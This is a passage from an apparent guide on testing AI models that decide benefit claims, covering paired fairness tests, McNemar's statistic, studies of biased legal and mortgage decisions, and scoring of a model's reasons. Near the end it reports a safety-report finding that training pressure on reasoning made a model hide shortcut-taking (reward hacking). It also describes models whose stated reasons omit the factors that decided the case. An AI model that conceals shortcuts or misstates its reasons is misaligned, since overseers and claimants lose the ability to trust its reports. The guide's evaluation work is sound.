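Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the result. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100, because it would round 100.4 down twice. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round up to 101. Models do a huge number of such additions, with far more digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a service handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that they can change the answer when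 the top two options are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2025), concludes that answers vary mainly because server load, and so batch size, varies.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much variation remains. At temperature zero, three of the four models they ran on their own computer always gave the same answer to the same case, and the fourth gave different answers in 2.7% of pairs of answers. For a model they accessed through an outside service, the answers differed in about 2% of pairs at temperature zero and about 10% at a temperature of 1.

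Some models don't allow the setting. An error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that one model accepts only the default of 1. A user in another forum thread, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that the newer version of Claude Opus rejects custom values.

A model that gives the same answer every time can still be close to giving the opposite one. Suppose it gives "approve" a 51% probability on a claim. At temperature zero it approves every time, but a slight change in wording could lower the probability to 49%, and then it would refuse every time. Repeated runs at temperature zero don't show how close the decision was. The zero setting also changes what a fairness test measures. If a different name lowers the probability from 51% to 49%, the decision changes at temperature zero, but the approval rate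 at temperature 1 falls by only 2 points. If the name lowers it from 95% to 85%, the decision stays the same at zero, but the approval rate at 1 falls by 10 points. The office should therefore test the model at the temperature it will use on real claims.

### Reordering, rewording and irrelevant details

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, compared several of these changes on one scale. Jev gave a probability for each of three possible responses to a consumer complaint, and Priest measured how much probability moved between responses. The average shift was 2.1 points when Jev scored the same text twice, 5.8 points when the three options appeared in reverse order, and 9.1 points when two programs had each rewritten the complaint in the same style. Rewording moved more than four times as much probability as repetition, so a model that is stable when the same text is repeated can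 still be sensitive to wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also distinguishes the two, since a change can make a model more stable across repeated calls but less stable across reworded prompts.

Real claimants also make typing mistakes. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos and informal spelling to short passages, or removed punctuation. Four models then classified each passage as supporting one person, supporting another or taking no side. Moderate damage changed about 2% of GPT-5.4's answers and 4% to 12% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

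These changes did not cancel out, because the models were much more likely to switch from "no side" to a named person than the reverse, by up to 120 times. The imbalance was smaller in the more robust models. In a benefit office, a similar imbalance could harm claimants who write in a second language. If typing errors mostly turn approvals into refusals, these claimants will be refused more often, even though the model does not use information about where they come from.

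The test for irrelevant details needs a detail that really is irrelevant. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to medical cases. A benefit office would have to be more careful, because someone who needs help getting to an interview may have worse mobility. The remark about the sister's car is safe to use only if the rules and the rest of the file make it irrelevant.

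### Why these flip rates are the baseline

Changing a claimant's name also changes the text, and any change in the text may affect the model's answer. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) shows why the share of judgments that change when group details change means little without the share that change when the same input is repeated. The models assessed the work of call-centre staff. When the tester changed details such as signals of group membership, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed 10.57% of its judgments and DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88%. On identical repeats, Claude changed none and DeepSeek changed 9.00%. Most of DeepSeek's changes could therefore be ordinary variation, while all of Claude's came from something in the altered text.

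Repeating the same case can't show whether an edit changed the answer because it changed the patient's gender or just because it changed the wording. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing the gender, it changed its answer on 14.1%. They then re-examined a published medical study with two Llama models, changing gender or writing style. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the change had more effect than repetition alone, but only 2 of those 14 changes had clearly more effect than rewording.

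The rewording has to change about as much text as the group signal does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, a small model's flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. If the office changes three words to signal ethnicity, it should compare the result with a rewording of about three words. Rewording can also accidentally alter the meaning, which raises the baseline flip rate and can hide a real group effect.

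A flip rate close to the baseline is still not evidence of fairness. Bellibatlu and colleagues show this with a short formula for yes-or-no decisions:

expected flip rate = average repeat flip rate of the two versions + (difference in approval probability)²

Suppose the model approves a claim 60% of the time under one name and 50% of the time under another. Two runs under the first name disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, and two runs under the second disagree 50% of the time, for an average of 49%. A run under the first name and a run under the second disagree 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. The name lowers one group's approval rate by 10 points but raises the disagreement rate by only 1 point. To find such an effect, the tester has to check which way the decisions change.

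### The paired test and McNemar's statistic

In a paired test, the model decides two versions of each case that differ only in a signal of group membership. For example, the office might prepare 1,000 such pairs.

| | Version B: approve | Version B: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Version A: approve** | 300 | 80 |
| **Version A: refuse** | 40 | 580 |

The model refuses 660 claims in version B and 620 in version A, a net gap of 4 percentage points. Only the 120 pairs with different answers show which version the model refuses more often, because the other 880 pairs got the same answer in both versions and add nothing to the gap.

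If group membership made no difference, each of the 120 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's statistic measures how far the split is from even. With b = 80 pairs refused only in version B and c = 40 refused only in version A:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (80 − 40)² ÷ (80 + 40) = 1,600 ÷ 120 = 13.3

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 13.3 about once in 4,000 tests. The 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 2 points.

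The office should report the flip rate, here 12% of pairs, next to the gap. Suppose that 11% also change when the office rewords the file by the same amount. The two-to-one split would still show that the group signal is not harmless, even though its flip rate is only one percentage point higher. With a 60–60 split, the gap and McNemar's statistic would both be zero, although 12% of claimants would still have received a different decision because of a name.

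When few pairs change, the tester should calculate the exact probability that coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven. If only four pairs change, all four will go the same way 12.5% of the time by chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a target of 25 changed pairs for planning. Their main model's answer flipped on 8.7% of repeats, so reaching that target would take about 290 cases.

An office that finds no gap should report the smallest gap its test was likely to detect. With 1,000 pairs and a flip rate of 12%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 3 percentage points but would often miss a gap of 1 point. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) includes both the smallest gap it was likely to detect and a baseline from repeated runs. It also uses two names for each group, because a model may react to a particular name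 for reasons unrelated to the group.

### Arbitrary variation and unequal treatment in consumer complaints

Priest's study, published in November 2026, separates the two problems that a flip rate combines. Priest used complaints about financial companies from a US government database. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, combining two ages, three types of area, two levels of education and three levels of income and status. Three systems then chose between no action, a correction without payment, and a payment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each gave one answer, and Jev gave three probabilities. Priest registered the main predictions in advance and tested them once on 72,000 rewritten versions of 1,000 new complaints.

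Each complaint had two independent rewrites in every style, and Jev scored each rewrite with the options in all six orders. This let Priest estimate how much the style, the particular rewrite and the option order each contributed to the variation in Jev's probability of a payment across versions of the same complaint.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| **Which model did the rewriting** | 47% |
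| **Wording of the particular rewrite** | 39% |
| **Order of options and variation between runs** | 12% |
| **The writer's apparent background (persona)** | 1.6% |

The 39% may include some persona effects that appeared with only one of the rewriting models, so 1.6% could be somewhat too low. Even so, most of the variation was arbitrary and came from wording and order.

The gaps between groups were small but consistent in direction. Complaints written in an older, more educated or higher-status style received slightly more generous responses. On the new complaints, the largest gap in payment rates was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles for GPT-4o-mini. Only 8.6% of that model's decisions were payments, so the high-school style received about 5% fewer payments than the college style. When Priest added 2,000 complaints from an earlier stage, the largest gap was 0.84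 points, between high and low status.

Decisions varied much more for individuals than for groups. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about payment 3.8% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% for Jev. For GPT-5-mini, 22.9% of complaints led to a payment in some styles but not in others. An audit of group averages would have missed nearly all of this variation, because most of the changes cancelled out.

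Small gaps would mean little if the systems ignored the text, so Priest changed facts that should matter, such as by adding a documented bank error that had cost the customer money. The range between a strengthened and a weakened complaint was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest style gap, depending on the system.

Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision reduced GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps by about 90%. The same step reversed two of Jev's gaps, and it did not make individual decisions detectably more stable for either system. An office that adopts this step has to test it as carefully as it tests the model.

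The main weakness is that language models wrote the styles, which are stereotypes of how groups write. Priest did not vary race, sex or dialect, and the breakdown of variation covers only Jev.

### Chinese criminal judgments

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, ran a much broader test. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, from a list of 65 characteristics. These included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. Sixteen models then sentenced the defendants. The study uses three measures:

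- **Inconsistency** is the share of judgments for which the model's output changes when the detail changes.
- **Bias** is a change that tends to go in one direction, such as longer sentences for men.
- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another.

A model can be biased even when it is equally inaccurate for both groups. In the study's illustration, real sentences are 150 months for both men and women, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is off by 50 months for both, but it treats women far more harshly.

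At temperature zero, the average inconsistency was over 15%, and Hu and colleagues report that outputs changed in around 18% of judgments. These figures include changes in either direction and whatever variation the models would have shown after a neutral rewording, so they don't measure the rate of discrimination. The models also gave criminal sentences rather than yes-or-no answers, so a small change in length may count as much as a large one.

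The evidence of bias is stronger because the study tested the direction of effects. Checking 96 altered details at a 10% threshold would produce about 10 false positives, so Hu and colleagues tested whether each model had more significant results than chance would explain. At temperature zero, 14 of 15 models did. Where these details had an effect, women generally received shorter sentences and defendants registered as rural residents tended to receive longer ones. Both patterns match earlier research on human courts.

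Models with more random outputs showed fewer significant biases, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the number further. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide bias instead of removing it. An office that compared two models only by their number of significant biases could choose the one with more random outputs.

Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately also showed more bias, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' habits. The average error was about 65 months, so none was close to usable. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering, so the results are a weak guide to current systems, though the method should remain useful.

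Some of the 65 details may also carry real information. Court level was one of the details with the most bias, but higher courts generally hear more serious cases. A model that gives longer sentences in higher courts may be inferring that the crime was more serious, although the facts in the file should still take priority.

### Mortgage applications with the neighbourhood changed

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, November 2026) reports a paired test that began with real mortgage applications. The applications were from 2023, in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas, and lenders had refused them all. Every application came from a neighbourhood where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian.

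The team made a second version of each application by replacing the figures for the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and its percentage of minority residents. The new figures came from a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, loan, debts and ratio of loan to property value stayed the same. Neither version gave the applicant's race. This produced 8,373 pairs.

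Four models decided both versions and chose from nine standard reasons whenever they refused. The models were small by current standards, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team used McNemar's test to compare refusals in 15 combinations of state and group, and adjusted for the number of tests.

| Model | Combinations with significantly more refusals for minority areas |
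|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 15 of 15 |
| **Llama-Open-Finance-8B** | 13 of 15 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 11 of 15 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 2 of 15 |

The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for applications from Hispanic areas of New York. Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the versions with a White neighbourhood. A version of Llama trained on financial material still had a gap of 13.1 points for the same group.

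The team then looked at pairs in which the model had refused both versions. The minority version usually received more reasons for refusal, even from Mistral, which refused the two versions at almost the same rate. In the same New York group, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority version and 2.56 for the White one. It included "other" in 51.3% of refusals for the minority version and 7.7% of those for the White version. Applicants given a specific reason may be able to reduce a debt or correct an income figure, but "other" doesn't tell them what to correct or dispute.

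Some of the reasons the models gave had no support in the file. Llama-3.1-8B cited inadequate collateral more often for minority areas, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often in 7 of the 15 combinations, although the application contained no credit history.

Instructions against bias had mixed effects. The team tried telling the model to be fair and follow the law, to ignore the neighbourhood, or to act as a fair lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

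| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| **Llama-Open-Finance-8B** | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

The explicit instruction halved Llama-3.1-8B's gap but did little to narrow the other models' gaps. The general instruction raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 points to 6.8 and also made the refusals vaguer. With it, models cited "other" significantly more often for minority areas in 35 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group, up from 20 without it.

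These results may not hold for the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use, because the team tested only small, older ones. The applications did not include credit scores or savings, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full file. The team also sent every prompt in one fixed format instead of the format each model was trained on. This could have weakened the instructions against bias in particular, because they were in the part of the prompt reserved for general instructions.

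Lenders had refused all of these applications, so a model that refused the minority version agreed with the lender. A test against recorded decisions would therefore have scored Llama-3.1-8B higher on its harsher answers. The gap shows unequal treatment, but not which treatment was right or what the models would do with applicants whom lenders had approved.

Another objection is that a model might react to any large change in a percentage, whatever it describes. Random sensitivity would not shift so many answers in one direction, but a general tendency to treat higher percentages as riskier could. A tester could check for this by adding an irrelevant percentage to the file and changing it by the same amount.

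### What a paired test misses

**Effects can cancel out.** If a model favours one group in back-injury claims and the other in mental-health claims, the overall gap may be zero. The office should calculate b and c separately for each main type of claim.

**An effect on the model's probabilities may not change its decision.** In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave models biographies of professors and nurses and changed the person's gender. This changed the larger model's decisions only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording the biography did. But changing the person's gender to female consistently lowered the model's probability of "professor", by enough to reduce a 50% chance to about 38%. The models' probabilities for most biographies were so close to 0% or 100% that the shift rarely changed the decision. The shift could change many decisions in an office with many borderline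 claims, so if the service provides probabilities, the tester should compare them as well as the decisions.

A model may ignore a line that gives the claimant's ethnicity but still respond to a name, postcode, clinic or writing style, so a finding of no effect applies only to the signal the tester changed. A paired test also can't detect incomplete interview notes, because both versions of the case contain the same notes.

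**The altered file may be unrealistic.** If the tester changes the warehouse worker's name but leaves a letter from her old school or a reference to her place of worship, the file may contradict itself, and the model may react to that. Changing her age could also change the right answer. Hu and colleagues left out some combinations for this reason, since a defendant's occupation, for example, can be legally relevant in a bribery case.

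Checking the altered files takes work. Priest used two other language models to check whether rewriting the complaints had changed any fact that could affect the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%, and they often disagreed about which ones. When Priest excluded every flagged rewrite, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still differed almost as often, so changed facts did not explain most of the instability. In a benefit office, someone who knows the rules should read a sample of pairs, without seeing the model's answers, and reject any in which the change could legitimately affect the decision.

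### When a consistent model is consistently wrong

A model can pass every test in this sequence and still make serious mistakes. For example, a model that refused every claim would have a flip rate of zero and no gap between groups. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on contracts, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 21 of 30 questions correctly in all twelve responses. The paper counts these questions separately from those on which a model repeated the same wrong answer, because both raise its consistency score.

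When a model reviews many cases, a consistent mistake can harm more people than disagreement among human reviewers, and it can be harder to notice. Suppose an office receives 40,000 claims a year, and 1,200 of them deserve approval but depend on a doctor's phrase like "short periods". If half the reviewers treat the phrase as too vague, they wrongly refuse about 600 people, while other reviewers approve similar claims. That is unfair, but a lawyer or supervisor can see the inconsistency and use the approved claims to challenge the refusals. A model that always treats the phrase as too vague refuses all 1,200. Similar claims then get the same answer, and changing the claimants' names doesn't alter it, so neither check reveals the mistake.

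Consistency tests can't find this mistake, because the model makes it in both versions of every pair. The office needs a reference answer, which it can get from a fresh expert review or from a constructed claim in which the physiotherapist's measurement determines the correct decision. Once the office finds the mistake, it should search past decisions for every claim with the same kind of phrase, because a consistent model will have refused them all.

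## Judging the reasons the model gives

A model that always treats "short periods" as too vague to count as evidence will pass every consistency test, but it will give that reason in each refusal. An expert who reads ten of those refusals would probably notice the mistake.

Reasons also matter to the claimant. If the warehouse worker's letter says only "refused", she has nothing to answer. If it says that nobody measured how long she can stand, she can point to the physiotherapist's figure of fifteen minutes, and a tribunal can check it. Even a correct refusal can do harm if it gives a false reason, because the claimant may base her appeal on a point that cannot help her.

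Raina and colleagues rank sound legal reasoning above correct prediction, because the legitimacy of courts in democratic societies depends on sound reasoning. Many claimants would disagree, since they would be better off with a poorly explained but correct award than with a well-explained but wrong refusal. But explanations matter much more to claimants who are refused than to those who receive an award, so an office with limited time should mostly read the explanations for refusals.

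### Four properties of good reasons

| Property | How to check it | A failure in the warehouse worker's case |
|---|---|---|
| **The facts cited are in the file** | Look up each fact | "The physiotherapist measured thirty-five minutes" |
| **The rule cited exists and applies** | Look up the rule in force at the time | The model applies a ten-minute limit that the office has abolished |
| **The conclusion follows** | Accept the facts and the rule, and see where they lead | "She can stand for fifteen minutes, so she is over the limit" |
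| **The stated reasons drove the answer** | Change the file and run the model again | The reasons discuss standing time, but the decision depends on the clinic's address |

Any careful clerk can check the facts, but checking the rule and the conclusion takes someone who knows the benefit. Nobody can tell by reading an explanation whether it describes how the model reached its decision, because a model can write a flawless explanation for a decision it reached in another way.

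A model can do well on one property and badly on another. In the European Court of Human Rights cases that Raina and colleagues used, every paragraph number that GPT-5.4 cited was real. It also found more than 80% of the paragraphs the court relied on, counting only those the model had been given. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the court's 13 or so, so it was less good at picking out the facts that mattered. The small models in the mortgage study made more basic errors. One cited the credit history of applicants whose files contained none.

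### A scoring procedure

1. **Split the decision into required findings.** The warehouse worker's claim needs two: that she can't stand for more than twenty minutes on most days, and that the condition will probably last a year. The scorer marks the reasons for each finding separately.
2. **Write the rubric before anyone sees an output.** A rubric is a marking guide. For the standing limit, it might require the reasons to cite the physiotherapist's measurement, compare it with twenty minutes and deal with the doctor's phrase. It should also list the faults that make reasons unsound, such as an invented fact. People who write the rubric after reading fluent answers tend to ask for what those answers contain.
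3. **Hide the author and the outcome.** The office mixes the model's reasons with reasons that its own reviewers wrote, puts them all in one format, and removes the recorded decision and the reference answer. This also shows how good the reviewers' reasons are.
4. **Have at least two people score each case, and report how often they agree.**

Each finding on the list needs more than two possible answers. *ImmigrationReason* (Afsharrad, 2026) used language models to break down 12,375 appeals office decisions on US employment-based immigration petitions into 45,290 separate findings. The appeals office found the requirement met in 18.0% of them and not met in 56.2%. In 19.8% it left the question open because another issue had already settled the case, and in 3.4% the applicant had dropped the point. It did not discuss the remaining 2.6%. A form with only "met" and "not met" would have misfiled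 the 23% that were left open or dropped. The benefit office would make the same mistake if it penalised a model for not deciding how long a claimant can stand when her injury will clearly heal within months.

Afsharrad's data also show how often human officers' decisions were upheld even though the appeals office disagreed with some of their reasons. The office dismissed or rejected 83.8% of the cases but fully agreed with the original officer in only 45.9%. It partly disagreed in 3,650 cases, and the totals imply that at least 1,600 of those ended in dismissal. The dataset includes about 9,000 quoted criticisms of the officers. Some officers had demanded evidence that the rules don't require, and some had ignored evidence in the file. A rubric should also cover omissions, because the facts given as reasons can all be true while the decisive one is missing.

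### Right decisions with unsound reasons

Suppose the office scores the model's reasons on 100 claims and uses a fresh expert review as the reference answer.

| | Sound reasons | Unsound reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right decision** | 68 | 19 | 87 |
| **Wrong decision** | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| **Total** | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The model is right on 87% of claims, but it is right with sound reasons on only 68%. The other 19 claims in the top row suggest that it may make more mistakes on future cases. The model might, for example, refuse whenever a doctor's letter contains no figures. If most such claimants in the sample happened to be ineligible, this habit caused few errors here, but it will cause more when the mix of claims changes. The 5 wrong decisions with sound reasons are worth rechecking, since they may be borderline claims or mistakes by the experts.

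The office can't skip this work and rely on the decision score. Raina and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's reasoning with the court's own assessment in 22 freedom-of-expression cases. The court asks four questions in such cases: whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed it, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students trained in the court's case law checked whether the model had covered each question and rated how comprehensive its answer was compared with the court's, from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. The study used three prompts, and the students rated 20 of the model's opinions from each.

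| What the prompt contained | Steps present | Average comprehensiveness | Right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The task only** | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| **An expert's description of the four steps** | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| **Steps the model drew from the court's official guide** | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |

The expert's description improved the reasoning but not the predictions. Across all 60 opinions, comprehensiveness scores averaged 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong.

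One case concerned printouts and photocopies that someone had posted to a prisoner in Turkey. GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the prison had withheld them unlawfully, then moved on without deciding. It gave weight to a Turkish ruling that a higher court had overturned. The European Court accepted that the measure was lawful because the parties didn't dispute it, but the model couldn't have known that they didn't. Its error on the last step is harder to excuse, because it missed the practical point, which the court accepted, that loose printouts are harder for prison staff to check than published books.

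However, the students' ratings are a rough measure. The students disagreed on whether a step was present in only 11 of 240 judgments, but nearly every step was present, so agreement corrected for chance was 0.14. Their comprehensiveness ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but this is likely by chance when most ratings are 4 or 5, and the corrected agreement was 0.09. This much noise would hide a modest link between good reasoning and correct predictions. The students also had the court's assessment, so they knew the outcome. The near-equal averages suggest that knowing it didn't lead them to mark wrong predictions down by much.

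A Polish study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), found worse faults by using a stricter marking scheme. It tested three models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to write a judgment based on a set of facts. Examiners award up to 30 points for the legal provisions used, 30 for analysis of the facts and only 10 for language, and the result counts for far less than the application of the law. To pass, candidates need 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

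The models could search statutes and past rulings, which the human candidates could not. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a small Polish model, 8. All three got zero for legal provisions. They applied real provisions to the wrong points and cited some articles that do not exist. Claude's ruling was largely correct, but its reasons misjudged deadlines and contradicted one another, so the ruling belongs with the 19 claims in the invented table. GPT-4.1's judgment looked professional and impressed the examiners at first sight, but it dealt with a legal problem that the case didn't contain.

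These marks cover one judgment per model, and all three models date from 2025. The team submitted the answers after the real exam had ended, so the examiners presumably knew that models had written them. According to the published account, the examiners also faulted Claude for naming one adjudicator instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several instead of one, in the same case. At least one of these criticisms must be wrong, and the study reports no measure of agreement among the examiners that would show how common such mistakes were.

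### Findings that contradict the decision

The office doesn't need a reference answer to check whether the model's decisions follow from its stated findings. Suppose the model finds both conditions met in 46 of 140 claims but approves only 41 of those, and it approves 3 others in which it found a condition unmet. Then 8 of its 140 decisions, or 5.7%, contradict its findings.

The disability-assessment study *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* tested people and models for this kind of mismatch. Eighteen physicians and 17 psychologists each read ten fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. Seven models each read 20 descriptions three times. For every case, the assessor rated the person's functioning from 1 to 5, then decided whether the person needed constant or long-term care. The ratings and care decisions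 had no statistically significant relationship in either group, though one would expect assessors to grant care more often when they rate functioning lower.

This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it sounds. The analysis appears to compare each assessor's ratings with the number of times that assessor granted care, rather than comparing the two answers on each case. With 35 experts, a correlation below about 0.33 would not be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. An office should make the comparison claim by claim, as in the example above.

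The interviews in the study are more informative. Physicians and psychologists rated functioning about equally, yet physicians granted care in 3.7 cases on average and psychologists in 5.4. The rule depends on whether people can meet their "basic life needs". Most physicians took this to mean tasks such as eating, dressing and moving about, while most psychologists included emotional and social needs. Most of the models gave the physicians' definition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also included communication but did not grant care more often as a result, so it may not have applied the criterion it stated. If a rule contains a phrase like "basic life needs", the office has to define it in the rubric, or scorers from different professions will mark the same reasons differently.

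A modest tone does not indicate quality either. On a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, the models averaged 41 out of 45 and the experts averaged 29. In both groups, scores were unrelated to how well decisions matched ratings.

### Using a model to grade the reasons

Expert scoring is slow, so testers often ask another language model to do it. They first have to check its scores against the experts' scores on a sample. The Polish team gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and asked it to mark the same three judgments.

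| Judgment written by | Legal provisions: examiners | Legal provisions: GPT-4o | Total: examiners | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 37 | 88 |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 | 90 |
| **Bielik** | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o marked the judgments too generously and failed to distinguish between them. Its totals ranged over only 5 points, while the examiners' ranged over 29. Subtracting a fixed amount from its marks would correct the generosity but still leave Bielik's total almost level with the others. However, GPT-4o's marks for language were close to the examiners', so a grader needs to be checked separately on each property it marks.

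Raina and colleagues tested three graders newer than GPT-4o: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three ranked the prompts in the same order as the students did, with the expert's description best. They matched the students less well on individual opinions, where their comprehensiveness scores had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. The graders agreed with one another more (0.41, corrected for chance) than the students did (0.09). Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders are consistent but can't replace people.

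The students' disagreement makes that conclusion less certain. If single raters agree at 0.09, a standard formula puts the reliability of the average of three at about 3 × 0.09 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a perfect grader would correlate with that average at about √0.23 = 0.48, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks respectable. An office can't validate a grader against experts who barely agree, so it should first improve the rubric until they agree more closely. It can also plant errors, such as replacing a real rule with an invented one in 50 sets of reasons, and count how many the grader catches.

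What graders are told about an answer's origin can also sway them. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models choose the better of two summaries and explain the choice. In most tests, one model had written both summaries with the same content. The team falsely labelled one summary as a language model's and the other as an older program's, then corrected the labels.

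| How the grader worked | Verdicts that changed after the correction |
|---|---|
| **Gave a verdict with a short explanation** | 76% to 85% |
| **Considered set criteria before the verdict** | 76% to 82% |
| **Quoted evidence first, then scored only from those quotes** | 5% to 22% |

The texts had not changed, so the graders' verdicts should not have changed either. Even when the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's used language that fitted the label, compared with at most 10% for the other three models.

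Some of the switching may have been a response to the correction itself, because false labels that were there from the start hardly moved the plain verdicts in the direction the labels favoured. The evidence-first graders also called most equal pairs a tie, which left fewer verdicts to overturn. The study gives no margins of error, and it covers small models and summaries, not legal decisions. Its precautions are still easy to adopt. The office should hide the recorded decision and the author from a model grader, as it does from human scorers, and make the grader quote the file before it gives a mark. A grader told that a reviewer refused the warehouse worker may look for faults in the reasons for approving her.

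### Whether the stated reasons drove the answer

The office usually sees only part of the reasoning the model writes before it answers. GPT-5.4 produced an average of 1,700 to 3,600 tokens (short pieces of text) of internal reasoning per human-rights case, which OpenAI charges for but does not release. The summary that OpenAI may provide instead was empty in 7% to 50% of cases, depending on the prompt. Even the full text might not show what caused the decision.

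A more direct test is to change one factor in the file, then check whether the decision changes and whether the reasons mention that factor.

| | Reasons mention the factor | Reasons don't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision changes** | The reasons may be a true account | The factor has a hidden influence |
| **The decision stays the same** | The factor may be decoration, or other evidence was enough | No sign of influence |

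Suppose the office takes 200 claims that the model approved and adds to each a note that the claimant once complained about the office, which has no bearing on entitlement. The model refuses 34 of them. When the office instead adds a neutral sentence of the same length, the model refuses 10, so the complaint accounts for roughly 24 refusals. The complaint appears in the reasons for 6 of the 34 refusals. At least 18 of the roughly 24 claimants refused because of the complaint would therefore receive a letter that doesn't mention it.

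The test also works on factors that should matter. If the model's reasons rest on the physiotherapist's figure of fifteen minutes, changing it to thirty-five should normally turn the approval into a refusal. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the figure, or the doctor's letter may have been enough without it. The tester can tell which happened by changing each document alone and then both together. The office can't test every factor, so it should start with those its reviewers have misused in the past.

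Training that acts on a model's explanations can make them less informative. One example comes from Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, which Dragan and Popa introduce in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), analyses a small training run to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. The analysis looks for shortcuts, which are ways to score well without properly doing the task. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions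 stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often.

A benefit office is unlikely to train its own model this way, but it could get a similar result with less effort. If reviewers object that the model's reasons keep mentioning a claimant's clinic, someone may tell the model to stop mentioning it. The clinic may still affect the decisions, so the office then has to change the clinic in a set of files and see whether the decisions change.

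## Deciding on use and checking after launch

Before the final test, the benefit office should decide what scores for the model's agreement, fairness, consistency and reasons would be good enough. A manager who has spent a year on the project and then sees a score of 88% will probably decide that 88% is acceptable.

### Pass marks

Each measure needs its own pass mark, because good results on routine claims don't make up for a dangerous fault elsewhere. The office can base the marks on how well its own reviewers perform and how much harm each error causes. A model can pass a small test by luck, so the office should require it to meet each mark even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error.

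Suppose the office uses new expert reviews as its reference answers and tests the model on 1,000 randomly chosen claims. It then adds claims until the test includes 400 eligible people in each of two ethnic groups and 300 eligible people who are terminally ill. Experts also read the model's reasons for 200 refusals.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Unfavourable end | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
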